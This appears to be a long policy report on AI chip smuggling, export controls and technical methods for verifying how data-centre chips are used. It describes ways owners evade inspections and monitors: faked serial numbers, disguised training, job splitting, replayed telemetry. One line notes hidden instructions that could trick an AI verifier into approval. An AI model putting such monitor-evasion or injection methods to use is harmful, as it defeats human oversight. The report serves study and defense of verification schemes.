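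AI servers commonly hold eight chips, which would mean the companies bought about 7,300 chips. If these were H100s running at 40% of peak speed, they could perform 10^25 FLOP, the European reporting threshold, in about 39 days. The average transaction was for only 22 servers, or about 180 chips, which would need more than four years to perform the same computation. A rule that applied only to unusually large orders could easily have missed purchases of this size. To notice the total, an official would have to add up sales over time and know which buyers were connected.

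A visit to the buyer might not have resolved the question either. Five people involved in smuggling told The Information, a technology news site, that they had got past recent inspections by Super Micro, according to TweakTown. Some customers copied the serial numbers of the servers they were buying and stuck them on other machines. Smugglers also changed the serial numbers that a server's own software displayed, so an inspector who compared the label with the screen could have found that they matched even though it was the wrong machine.

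These accounts come from smugglers who had escaped detection, so they cannot show how often inspections fail. But American prosecutors alleged similar label-copying in the 2026 case mentioned earlier. Signed replies from the chips would be harder to fake than labels, but to get them the inspector would have to switch on every server in a warehouse, or a sample of them.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

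Court cases give the most reliable figures, though they cover only what investigators have found. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’ list* quotes the departments' statement that the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, each billion dollars would represent 25,000 chips, so "billions" would mean at least 50,000. The charges may include chips that never reached China.

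Import figures can suggest a larger flow of smuggled chips, but they are hard to interpret. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies, after Washington restricted sales to China. Some of those chips probably went on to China. Others stayed in local data centres and served Chinese customers over the internet, which seemed to be legal at the time. Counting all the unusual imports as smuggled would greatly overstate smuggling.

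A better method would be to subtract the number of chips inspectors can locate from the number manufacturers have sold. If Nvidia had sold 100,000 chips to buyers in a country and inspectors could find 85,000, buyers could have smuggled out at most 15,000. The true number could be much lower, since some of the missing chips might be broken, in storage or in a building nobody had visited. This calculation needs sales records and site counts for the same period.

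### What Huang told Congress about diversion

In a November 2025 interview with Bloomberg, Jensen Huang said Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. By then, Megaspeed had been on Nvidia's no-sell list for five months. On 1 December 2026, Huang told House committees that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. He also said Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, according to the statement in CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*.

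Two days later he made a broader admission to the Senate Banking Committee. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He blamed a complicated supply chain in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell complete machines to data centres and cloud companies. He suggested that the smuggling happens several sales later.

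These statements can all be consistent, because believing that some buyer smuggles chips is different from having proof against a particular one. But a seller's assurance may be weak evidence, since a company that does not look inside the boxes has no reason to believe that a customer is cheating. According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, the chief executive said he learned only "sometime later" of the decision to stop selling to a customer because it had resisted an inspection, and could not remember when.

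It was also unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for complying with export controls. Lawmakers said that Huang had described Teter as responsible, while Teter told them he was not. Representative Brian Mast concluded that Nvidia's controls had probably been those of a company making video-game chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). That is a politician's judgement after a closed meeting. Whether or not it is right, a reporting duty needs a named person who must act on a warning.

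Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying when he said he had counted all of Megaspeed's chips, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). She pointed to reports that some of them had turned up in Shanghai. Even an accurate count would not rule that out, because the owner could have moved the chips the following week.

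### What Nvidia now requires

On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's first appearance, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (specialised AI cloud companies) outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence. According to the release, quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, the software lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia also said it would continue its post-shipment checks at customers' sites, and it created a chief compliance officer post that will report to both the chief executive and the board.

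Combining software checks with site visits makes sense because software can check chips every day and a visitor can look for chips that have never been switched on. This would have helped somewhat in the Indonesian case if Nvidia had known how many chips should be responding from that site and had asked why none were. A rule could, for example, require every chip to send its first reply within 60 days of delivery. But a short deadline would produce many false alarms, because honest buyers also leave computers in boxes for months.

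TechRadar notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a company that refuses, and TecnoAndroid adds that Nvidia has not given neoclouds a date by which they must comply. It is also unclear whether BIS will receive an alert when a chip disappears or will see the data only during an audit. In that case, BIS might not learn that a chip was missing until it had some other reason to check.

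Coverage, now about 100,000 chips, would have to grow quickly to keep up with new sales. A single planned campus on the Indonesian island of Batam could receive up to 170,000 chips in 2027 and 2028, according to Anews. The requirement also applies only to neoclouds, at least as Nvidia has described it, so a smuggler could buy through an ordinary trading company.

### Two bills that would bring in more reports

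The Chip Security Act would require location checks and oblige manufacturers to report credible signs of diversion to BIS. In early December 2026 the bill was still before Congress, with support from both parties, and The Korea Times reported that lawmakers wanted to act on chip exports before the end of the year. Until it passes, Nvidia's requirement is a company policy that Nvidia can change.

The reporting duty would matter most when a seller learns something that the government does not know. In the Megaspeed case, Commerce was already investigating in 2024, so a report from Nvidia might not have been the first warning. But officials could still have used the information that Megaspeed did not want inspectors to see every box. A seller and a regulator could easily disagree about whether such an impression counts as a credible sign. A law could avoid this dispute by naming specific events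 that must be reported, such as a refused inspection or a serial number that appears at two sites.

Sellers also have a financial reason to interpret their duty narrowly, because they may lose a customer by reporting it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would offer rewards to informants. Someone who packs the servers or copies the labels may know about a diversion long before an inspector visits. Insiders sometimes talk, as the five people who described their methods to journalists did, but a reward may also attract false or exaggerated tips. BIS would have to investigate those tips with the same inspectors it needs for its other checks.

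### A trigger based on who uses the chips

Even a perfect location check would miss some of what the US government now wants to prevent. Hindustan Times cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian data centre called A201, due to open in 2027 with Nvidia's most advanced servers, is expected to supply computing power to a large Chinese technology company. A location check there would find the chips where the owner had declared them.

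A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers this kind of remote access. It requires a licence when a supplier knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another listed country. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 H100s, or 94 eight-chip servers.

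This trigger is much stricter than those in the AI laws. 750 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. The rule also adds up capacity across linked data centres, so an owner can't avoid it by splitting a shared cluster between two buildings.

The duty to get a licence can begin long after the chips are delivered. Suppose a Malaysian data centre has 2,000 H100s and rents 500 of them to a Chinese company. The total is 8 million units, so no licence is needed on this ground. If the customer later asks for 800, the total rises to 12.8 million and the owner must get a licence from BIS. Location checks would not reveal the change, so BIS would depend on the owner to report it. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), owners already above the limit have 90 days from the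 rule's effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule counts awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, which makes it harder for suppliers to claim ignorance. Suppliers have to ask whether a data centre's customers belong to Chinese or other restricted companies, and BIS expects them to keep records of the answers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. BIS can also impose a licence requirement by telling a supplier that a particular shipment carries an unacceptable risk. Megaspeed's reluctance to open its boxes would be a similar warning sign about where the chips are.

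This information is weak because most of it comes from the customer. A Chinese company could rent chips through an intermediary whose owners appear to be Malaysian. The rule covers such indirect access, but the data centre has to find out who is behind the intermediary. Customer records help catch a careless operator but are less useful if the operator and the customer are working together.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet regular reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also ended a programme under which BIS could approve foreign data centres in advance. Advance approval is a natural point at which to demand an inventory and a right to inspect, though BIS could still attach such conditions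 to individual licences.

The rule may face a challenge over whether BIS can control services as well as shipments. BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it clearer authority. That support suggests BIS itself thought it needed a new law, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it stalled in the Senate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. BIS now says its rules have prohibited such services since 2023, an interpretation that surprised lawyers and could expose companies to penalties for past contracts.

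Nvidia has said it will apply the rule worldwide and supports legislation to back it. Fleet Intelligence estimates where chips are, but an official who doubted a data centre's customer list would also need records of which jobs ran on the chips and who submitted them.

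## Can the use of known chips be verified from records read only when needed?

After a training job ends, an inspector can still count the chips that ran it but can learn almost nothing about the job from them. The next job overwrites the weights, data and code in their memory, and the owner can copy the finished model to another building. Chips hold no lasting physical evidence like the plutonium samples that inspectors used to check North Korea's account of its past production, so inspectors who want to check last month's work need a record made at the time.

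Recording therefore has to happen before the trigger. Suppose an employee reports in October that a data centre trained a forbidden model in June. If recording starts only after the report, the records won't show what the chips did in June. Event-triggered checks of use need equipment that records all the time, or at random moments that the owner can't predict, even if nobody reads most of the records. The owner also has to keep the records long enough for inspectors to read them after a late trigger.

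### Shavit's protocol

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) first proposed checking training runs in this way. Chinchilla is a language model whose training took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The protocol assumes an owner who will break the rules only if it can still appear to follow them.

At random moments, on average once every ten days in Shavit's example, each chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the job and takes a snapshot, which is a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory. The timing is random so that the owner can't load harmless weights just before a snapshot. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each snapshot contains only some of the weights. The owner stores the snapshot. The firmware calculates a hash of it and either keeps the hash on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs the hash and sends it to a server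 that the inspector trusts. The hash commits the owner to those weights, because the owner can't find different weights with the same hash.

The owner also keeps a transcript of every training job. It contains the settings, the training data in the order the model received it, and full copies of the weights from different stages. At first the inspector receives only hashes of the transcript.

Inspectors then choose chips at random from a register of who owns which chips. They visit the data centre, or the owner sends the chosen chips to a neutral site. The inspectors check each chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for physical signs of tampering. The owner must produce a transcript that explains how training led to each snapshot.

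To test a transcript, inspectors repeat short segments of the job, since repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original. They start from one saved copy of the weights, train on the recorded data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. The two must match within a small tolerance rather than exactly, because hardware noise makes even identical training runs diverge. Inspectors do this on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Programs on the same cluster can then check the transcript against the rules, for example by adding up the compute used or testing what the finished model can do.

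Sampling keeps the number of inspections down. A chosen chip exposes a hidden job if it took part and made at least one snapshot during it. With f snapshots a day over T days, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−fT), which is 95% for 0.1 snapshots a day over 30 days. If the job used a share q of the owner's chips for the whole period, the number of chips to inspect for a probability p of catching it is

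s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q(1 − e^(−fT))).

An owner of 10,000 H100s could perform about 10^24 FLOP by using 1,000 of them for a month. Inspectors would need to check 24 of the 10,000 chips for a 90% chance of finding evidence of that job. If the job used only 100 chips, they would need to check 242.

These numbers apply to a job that the rules forbid from the start. If the rules allow training up to a certain limit, a snapshot taken before the job reaches that limit does not prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for jobs that reach at least twice the limit.

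Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to find any run of about 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. They would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of checks rises in proportion to the number of chips, so a world with 30 million such chips would need about 700 inspectors.

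### Could an owner fake the transcript?

The protocol works only if inspectors can recognise a false transcript, and nobody had proved that they could. Shavit adapted the repeating of segments from "proof of learning", a method that Jia and colleagues had published in 2021 to let developers prove they had trained a model. Other researchers then found ways to fake those proofs. Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger opponent, since the owner knows the real transcript and may be willing to use more compute on a forgery than it used on the original job.

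An owner could present a long training run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every job to start from weights produced by a known random-number generator. Owners could also submit hashes of their settings and training data before they knew which weights the snapshots would capture. This is harder in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the training data do not exist beforehand. Inspectors might also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that an owner could not be sure a forgery would pass.

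Many chips that companies had bought by 2023 lacked the security features the firmware needs, and an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine those features on newer chips. Shavit relied on inspectors to find the damage afterwards. Some chips would also have to be exempt from snapshots, because firmware had no simple way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. An owner could try to run a forbidden job on the exempt chips.

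The method requires pausing for snapshots, repeating segments and storing a great deal of data. Each full copy of the weights may take up terabytes. If a job saved a two-terabyte copy every hour for a month, the owner would have to keep 1,440 terabytes until an inspector had checked it. Shavit thought owners would accept an extra cost of 1% much more easily than 20%, but had no working system to measure the actual cost.

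### Moving the record outside the chip

Later designs kept Shavit's hashes, samples and repeated computations, but many moved the recording to separate devices. Inspectors could then use equipment they built themselves and monitor chips that lack secure firmware.

Baker and colleagues include recording on the chip as one of six layers of verification. Two others use devices outside the chip. Network taps copy the data that chips exchange, and analogue sensors measure physical quantities such as power use. The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. These need little new technology and could give inspectors a reason to open the technical records, but they may fail if the people involved are loyal or lie well. The layers are meant to work largely independently, so that a cheating owner would have to defeat them all.

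With analogue sensors, inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work to confirm its results, then compare the total declared work with the amount the chips appear to have done. Suppose declared jobs account for 60% of the available time on 10,000 H100s over a month, but the power readings suggest that the chips were busy 90% of the time. The difference is equivalent to 3,000 chips running all month, which could perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

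The owner might blame the difference on inefficient software. To check this, inspectors would need to know how fast a given job should run and how much power it should use, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Verification also lacks software that can determine from network traffic whether a cluster did only the declared work, and enclosures that reveal tampering. The strongest network taps would also need redesigned hardware next to the chips. Baker and colleagues expect that, until there is substantial progress on such problems, states could probably get around both the on-chip and off-chip layers.

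### MIRI's design for rivals who trust none of each other's chips

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working draft by Cankaya, develops the network option in more detail. Cankaya assumes that the inspector and the owner are rival governments, each of which suspects the other's chips of containing hidden faults. Such suspicions are hard to disprove. Researchers have built malicious circuits by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope.

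Taps around a group of servers work like the gateway described earlier, which Cankaya also helped design. The owner keeps the recorded traffic and a "manifest" of what each part was. The inspector picks hashes, either at random or because something looks suspicious, and the owner must supply the matching parts.

The owner feeds this data into a small, isolated group of computers inside its own building. The group includes at least three sets, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each set checks that the data match the hashes, repeats the computation and tests whether the computation followed the rules. The result leaves the building only if all the sets agree.

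An inspector's computer that is simple enough to trust will be too slow to run a large model. It can instead pass the inputs to a faster, untrusted chip while withholding the owner's claimed result. Because the fast chip doesn't have that result, it can't copy it and has to do the calculation.

If the owner can't produce data that match a hash, the owner fails the check. A computation that gives a different result when rerun is more ambiguous, since the cause may be a software error or a random fault in memory. The two sides would have to test the system beforehand to learn how often these innocent mismatches occur.

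Cankaya gives a formula for how many records to check. If a fraction x of the records is false and the inspector checks n at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − x)^n. Checking 300 records gives a 95% chance of catching an owner who has falsified 1% of them, however many records there are. If only 0.1% are false, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. The inspector can also recheck old records with better software, so an owner who avoids detection today may still get caught later.

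### What the taps could miss

The design needs continuous checks on who and what enters the building, and sensors for radio signals and sound, to rule out hidden connections that bypass the taps. Cankaya doesn't expect to stop every leak, but aims to limit hidden channels to less than a few kilobits per second. At 1 kilobit per second, it would take about 25 years to smuggle out a model with 100 billion parameters of 8 bits each. A 2,000-character answer would take only 16 seconds, so the limit makes it much harder to smuggle out a model than to smuggle out its answers.

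A hidden job might also send nothing out until later. Cankaya suggests checking whether the declared work accounts for all the memory and computing time. Inspectors could fill a server's memory with random data and then quickly ask for pieces of it. A server still storing a hidden model would not have room for all of it. Filling the working memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling its drives would take hours, during which it could not do normal work. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that response time can reveal whether the data came from the right server or a neighbouring one.

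The design currently suits inference (running a finished model) better than training. For inference, a tapped group can be as small as a few hundred chips, because most of the heavy traffic stays inside it. Training may require a boundary around the whole cluster, or taps on the much faster links between its chips. Cankaya leaves open whether inspectors could cheaply sample the light in those links.

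Companies already use similar network equipment for other purposes. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, has 60 devices in Frankfurt that copy and timestamp trading traffic. But Cankaya's complete system exists only as a design, and engineers have not yet built one important part, a fixed-function device that would remove hidden messages from network traffic. The draft's target is a cost below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%, but nobody has measured what the system would cost. For 10,000 chips at the $40,000 each assumed earlier, those limits would be $40 million and $4 million.

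### Can another computer repeat the calculation?

Shavit and Cankaya both rely on repeating part of the owner's work. This is difficult because computers round the results of their calculations, so the order of the steps can change the answer. In arithmetic with three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 gives 101. AI chips add numbers in different orders depending on how the owner divides up a job. A tiny difference in the result can make a language model output a different word, which may change the rest of its answer.

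Inspectors could accept small differences when a calculation is repeated, as Shavit's protocol does, but an owner might use this tolerance to hide information or alter the calculation. Cankaya argues that the calculation can be repeated exactly if the owner records the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the job among chips, and the number of requests the chips processed together at each step. Only the number of requests changes during inference.

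Cankaya demonstrated this on Qwen3 4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, using a proof-of-concept program that reproduces the original order of additions on different hardware. He had not optimised the program for speed. He also cites Verde, which obtained identical results on several types of Nvidia chip by fixing the order of operations and using more precise arithmetic. Another method he cites, DiFR, is a statistical test that tolerates small differences. The draft gives no error rates for these methods. All three concern inference, so they do not settle whether inspectors could reliably check segments of a very large training run.

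### Recognising training from a chip's power use

Inspectors would have to repeat far less work if they could tell from outside whether a chip was training a model. They could leave the detailed records closed unless what they observed conflicted with the declaration. Scher and Thiergart considered several signs of training. They thought the precision of the arithmetic would be an unreliable sign, because some developers use low precision for training as well as inference. Watching for repeated changes to the weights in memory looked more promising, since inference leaves the weights unchanged, but they expected this method to take up to three years to develop.

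More recently, Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used a program to classify chips' work from readings the chips already provide, such as power and temperature. They tested nine models of chip and 20 kinds of disguise. The program's accuracy averaged 98.2% on disguises it had not seen before, but was only 42.6% on the hardest one. An owner could also cheat more simply by replaying old readings from an innocent job, because the owner's software supplies them.

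An outside sensor avoids that problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested one by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. The test used 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip updated the model's weights, which caused a short drop in power.

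They then recorded four kinds of disguised training. The hardest to detect mixed ordinary inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights. The table gives the share of training that the classifier detected, with ranges that reflect differences between AI models.

| Disguise | Classifier with no examples of disguised training | Classifier with examples of the other three disguises |
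|---|---|---|
| Splitting weight updates into pieces | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing training down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing LoRA training with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same, with an added rule that looks for the drop in power | 90–100% | 98–100% |

Disguise also reduced training speed by between 28% and 69% compared with ordinary training of the whole model, so a 29-day job would take roughly 40 to 94 days. But an owner with time to spare might accept the delay, and might think of a disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp didn't test.

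### Comparing the signal with the declared work

A system that looks for known forms of training may miss training disguised in a new way. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead trained a program to recognize the declared work and flag everything else. He recorded 23.4 hours of activity on one H200, using a small language model with 168 million parameters. The program detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

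That false-alarm rate would be a serious problem in a large data centre. If 10,000 chips each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 27,000 a day. The rate is uncertain, however, because it is based on only one alarm. Inspectors could also ignore alarms that affected a single chip, since a large training job would involve thousands at once. But an experiment on one chip can't show how often false alarms would occur on many chips at the same time.

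The method also depends on the recordings from which the program learns what is normal. Kimpson used about 28 minutes of declared work to set the alarm threshold. When he added 90 seconds of ordinary training to those recordings, the program stopped detecting one form of hidden training altogether. It raised no extra alarms, so an inspector would not have noticed the failure. Testing it with ordinary training would not have revealed the failure either, because the program still caught more than 99% of that. Inspectors would therefore have to be sure that no training took place while they made the initial recordings.

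### A power meter for the whole building

Sensors on every chip would be intrusive and expensive, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked at the power supply of a whole data centre instead. During training, chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, and their power use rises and falls together. The paper presents a program that follows this rhythm even when it gradually speeds up or slows down. The program needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

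Kimpson and colleagues tested a program that detects AI training from a data centre's power use. They used simulated data because they had no measurements from a suitable data centre. The program detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings. It raised false alarms in 1% of recordings without the main training job, or about three a day for one data centre. Combining a day's recordings reduced the rate to about one false alarm per 1,000 days.

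Of the eight ways of hiding training that were tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work between weight updates was very effective. In its strongest form, it hid training in 73% of the five-minute recordings, and 13% of training runs that used it escaped detection for a full day. But it also made the model learn less from the same data. In an experiment with a model of 30 million parameters, the owner needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. It isn't clear whether the increase would be as large for a leading model.

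A meter of this kind detects a rhythm that may not come from training, since large batches of inference could produce a similar pattern. If the rules allow some training, the meter also can't distinguish a permitted job from a forbidden one. An owner could smooth out the rhythm with batteries, which data centres may install anyway to protect the electricity grid. Inspectors could counter this by putting a meter between the batteries and the chips.

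Kimpson and colleagues note that the total energy on the meter sets only a weak limit on how much computing a cheating owner could have done, so it is not an easy substitute. This weak limit is also a problem for the accounting that Baker and colleagues propose. The rhythm would be more useful as a trigger, since an unexpected signal could lead inspectors to open the network records for those hours.

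### What cloud companies can see

Besides its billing records, a cloud company may be able to collect readings of power use and chip activity. These readings are more likely to be false if the customer controls the whole machine than if the cloud company controls the software that collects them and has no reason to protect the customer. Some chips can encrypt a customer's work so that the cloud company can't read it, but this would not hide how many chips the customer used or for how many hours.

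Individual customers' bills can still be misleading. Scher and Thiergart recommend assuming that one actor could be coordinating all of a cloud company's customers. For example, twenty customers might each rent 500 H100s for 29 days and perform 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Together they would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although each account would be far below it.

If the 20 customers trained one model simultaneously, they would have to exchange large amounts of data, which the cloud company might notice. They could avoid most of this traffic by taking turns, with each customer continuing from the weights that the previous one saved. The job would take 20 times as long, and the main evidence of a connection might be a file that one account stored and another opened. A cloud company that kept only billing records would have no record of that exchange.

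### Protecting the owner's secrets

Owners may object to these records because they can contain customers' conversations and trade secrets. The main technical response is to keep the data in the owner's building and give the inspector only hashes and brief results. In Cankaya's design, the owner also receives a copy of everything the taps send out and can check that it contains only the correct hashes.

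The inspector's computer could still leak one bit of information by deliberately causing a check to fail, so the two sides would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate. Even a few leaked bits might matter, because the isolated computers handle the owner's most valuable secrets. But these computers may fill only three server racks, which are easier to guard than a whole data centre.

Some rules concern what people use a model for, so checking compliance requires reading their conversations with it. Cankaya suggests having an AI system inside the isolated computers read them and return only a short verdict. No human inspector would see the conversations, but an owner might hide instructions in them that trick the AI system into approving them.

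Power sensors' readings can reveal secrets even though the sensors do not copy data directly. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of AI models. Their own probe took 10 million readings a second, but the classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many. Inspectors could therefore use a slower probe, which should reveal less. A building's meter that takes two readings a second would probably reveal even less.

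Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the isolated computers unnecessary. An owner could use them to prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output, without revealing the model's weights. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Three hundred such checks would take that chip about 2.8 days, which could be practical for a small sample. But these proofs use whole numbers and so do not exactly reproduce the rounded arithmetic of AI chips. Standard versions also require the owner to disclose the model's architecture, which it may want to keep secret.

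## How should triggers be set, and how often would they miss a violation?

Before a discrepancy in a power meter or chip register can trigger an inspection, someone must decide how large it has to be. If the limit is too low, inspectors spend their time on faulty meters and ordinary repairs, and if it is too high, a violator can stay below it. Inspectors can't eliminate both false alarms and missed violations, but they can estimate how often each will happen and plan their checks and visits accordingly.

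### What a usable trigger needs

Suppose inspectors monitor a data centre with 10,000 H100s by comparing its power use with the jobs it declares. A usable rule might apply when a week's power use implies more work than the declared jobs explain, and the excess is greater than an agreed share of the site's capacity. The owner would then have three days to explain the difference. If the owner failed to do so, the inspectors would open the network records for that week.

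This rule has a measurable quantity (unexplained chip time), a baseline (the power that the declared jobs should need), a margin for measurement errors, a time limit and a defined response. The inspectors own the meter, so they can notice the event even if it goes unreported. A rule against "unusual power use" would lack most of these features, so the two sides could argue about what was usual, and nobody would know what had to happen next.

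*IAEA Safeguards Implementation at Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (1985) describes four numbers the IAEA uses to set its triggers: the quantity of material that matters, how soon inspectors should notice its loss, the probability of detecting the loss, and the probability of a false alarm. For material accounting, the agency planned for a detection probability of 90–95% and a false-alarm probability below 5%. According to the booklet, physics alone cannot determine such values, and the agency chose them partly by political judgement.

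The IAEA based the detection time on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. When the booklet was published, estimates of that conversion time ranged from 7–10 days for plutonium metal to a year for natural uranium. The closest equivalent for chips is the time needed to finish a forbidden job. A job of 10^25 FLOP would take 29 days on 10,000 H100s and 2.9 days on 100,000. Monthly checks might be frequent enough for the smaller site but far too infrequent for the larger one.

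### Thresholds, changes, missed reports and discrepancies

| Trigger | Example | How an owner could evade it | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A training job passes 10^25 FLOP | Split the job or report a false total | A slightly wrong estimate |
| Change | A seal opens, or a chip answers from a new place | Start cheating before inspectors record what is normal | Repairs and new equipment |
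| Missed report | A chip does not answer, or a monthly declaration does not arrive | Send false reports on time | Network failures and understaffed offices |
| Discrepancy | Power use does not fit the job register | Falsify both sources so that they agree | Meter errors and inefficient software |

Thresholds are the easiest triggers to write into law, which is probably why current AI laws use them. Their weakness is that developers usually measure their own totals, although the cloud companies' records that Heim and colleagues want to use could provide a second figure.

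A trigger based on change needs a baseline recorded when no violation was taking place. In the power experiments described earlier, hidden training became harder to detect when the recordings of normal work included some training. Missed reports are easy to detect, since software can check whether an expected message has arrived. But a violator can avoid this trigger by sending false reports on time.

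Discrepancies between two records are the hardest triggers to evade, provided different people produce the records. An owner who deletes a job from the register must also make the power readings match, and perhaps a cloud company's bill. The IAEA relies on this kind of trigger because it does not expect to see anyone removing nuclear material. Most of the anomalies it finds have innocent causes, such as recording or measurement errors.

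### Splitting a job to stay below a threshold

If a rule covers only jobs above 10^25 FLOP, a developer could split 2 × 10^25 FLOP of work into five jobs of 4 × 10^24 FLOP, each starting from the weights the previous one saved. This is an example of "compute structuring", splitting or modifying work to avoid a rule. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist derive a detection method from what cloud companies can realistically observe, and conclude that it would catch the forms of structuring they considered.

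*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* points out that adding up jobs across cloud companies works only if each company can recognise training on its own chips. If a customer can pass off training as inference, the company will leave that job out, and the total will not reveal the violation.

The usual answer to splitting is an aggregation rule, which sets out the pieces of work that regulators add together. Regulators could count all the training that contributed to one set of weights, so the five jobs would count as one. The rule would also need to cover related companies. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) defines a developer as whoever undertakes the creation of a model, even if that includes several legal entities. Under that definition, three subsidiaries that each contributed 8 × 10^24 FLOP to a model would count as one developer with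 a total of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The same paper opposes an industry group's proposal to leave out repeated computations and abandoned branches of training, because developers could exploit the omissions, for example by labeling part of their useful work as abandoned. The European guidelines, which exclude failed experiments, may have a similar weakness.

A trigger based on total compute also needs a set period over which to add it up. If the total resets every January, a developer can perform 9 × 10^24 FLOP in December and another 9 × 10^24 in January without passing the 10^25 threshold in either year. A rolling twelve-month total would reach 1.8 × 10^25.

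When a developer uses several cloud companies, someone must combine their records. Competing companies are unlikely to show each other their customer lists, so each would probably have to send totals to a regulator. The cloud companies would also have to know who their customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommends that the US government require them to check customers' identities, as banks already do.

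*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends also monitoring computing below the reporting threshold, partly to detect structuring, which means splitting a large job into smaller ones to avoid reporting. If cloud companies recorded every job above 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need at least 20 unrecorded jobs to reach 2 × 10^25. Several jobs just under the reporting threshold, all from new customers, would be a reason to look more closely.

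An owner can evade triggers by dividing hardware among sites, as well as by dividing jobs. Scher and Thiergart expect distributed training to let several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each work on one large model, so inspectors may need to monitor fairly small data centres. To make this evasion harder, Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends registering clusters by chip memory as well as speed.

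Aggregation also flags people who are not evading anything. If 300 research groups at a university each use 5 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, the university's total is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, even though no group has trained a large model. A high combined total should therefore prompt a question about whether the jobs are connected. Evidence that one job started from another's saved weights would be much stronger grounds for suspicion.

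### How many chips must inspectors check?
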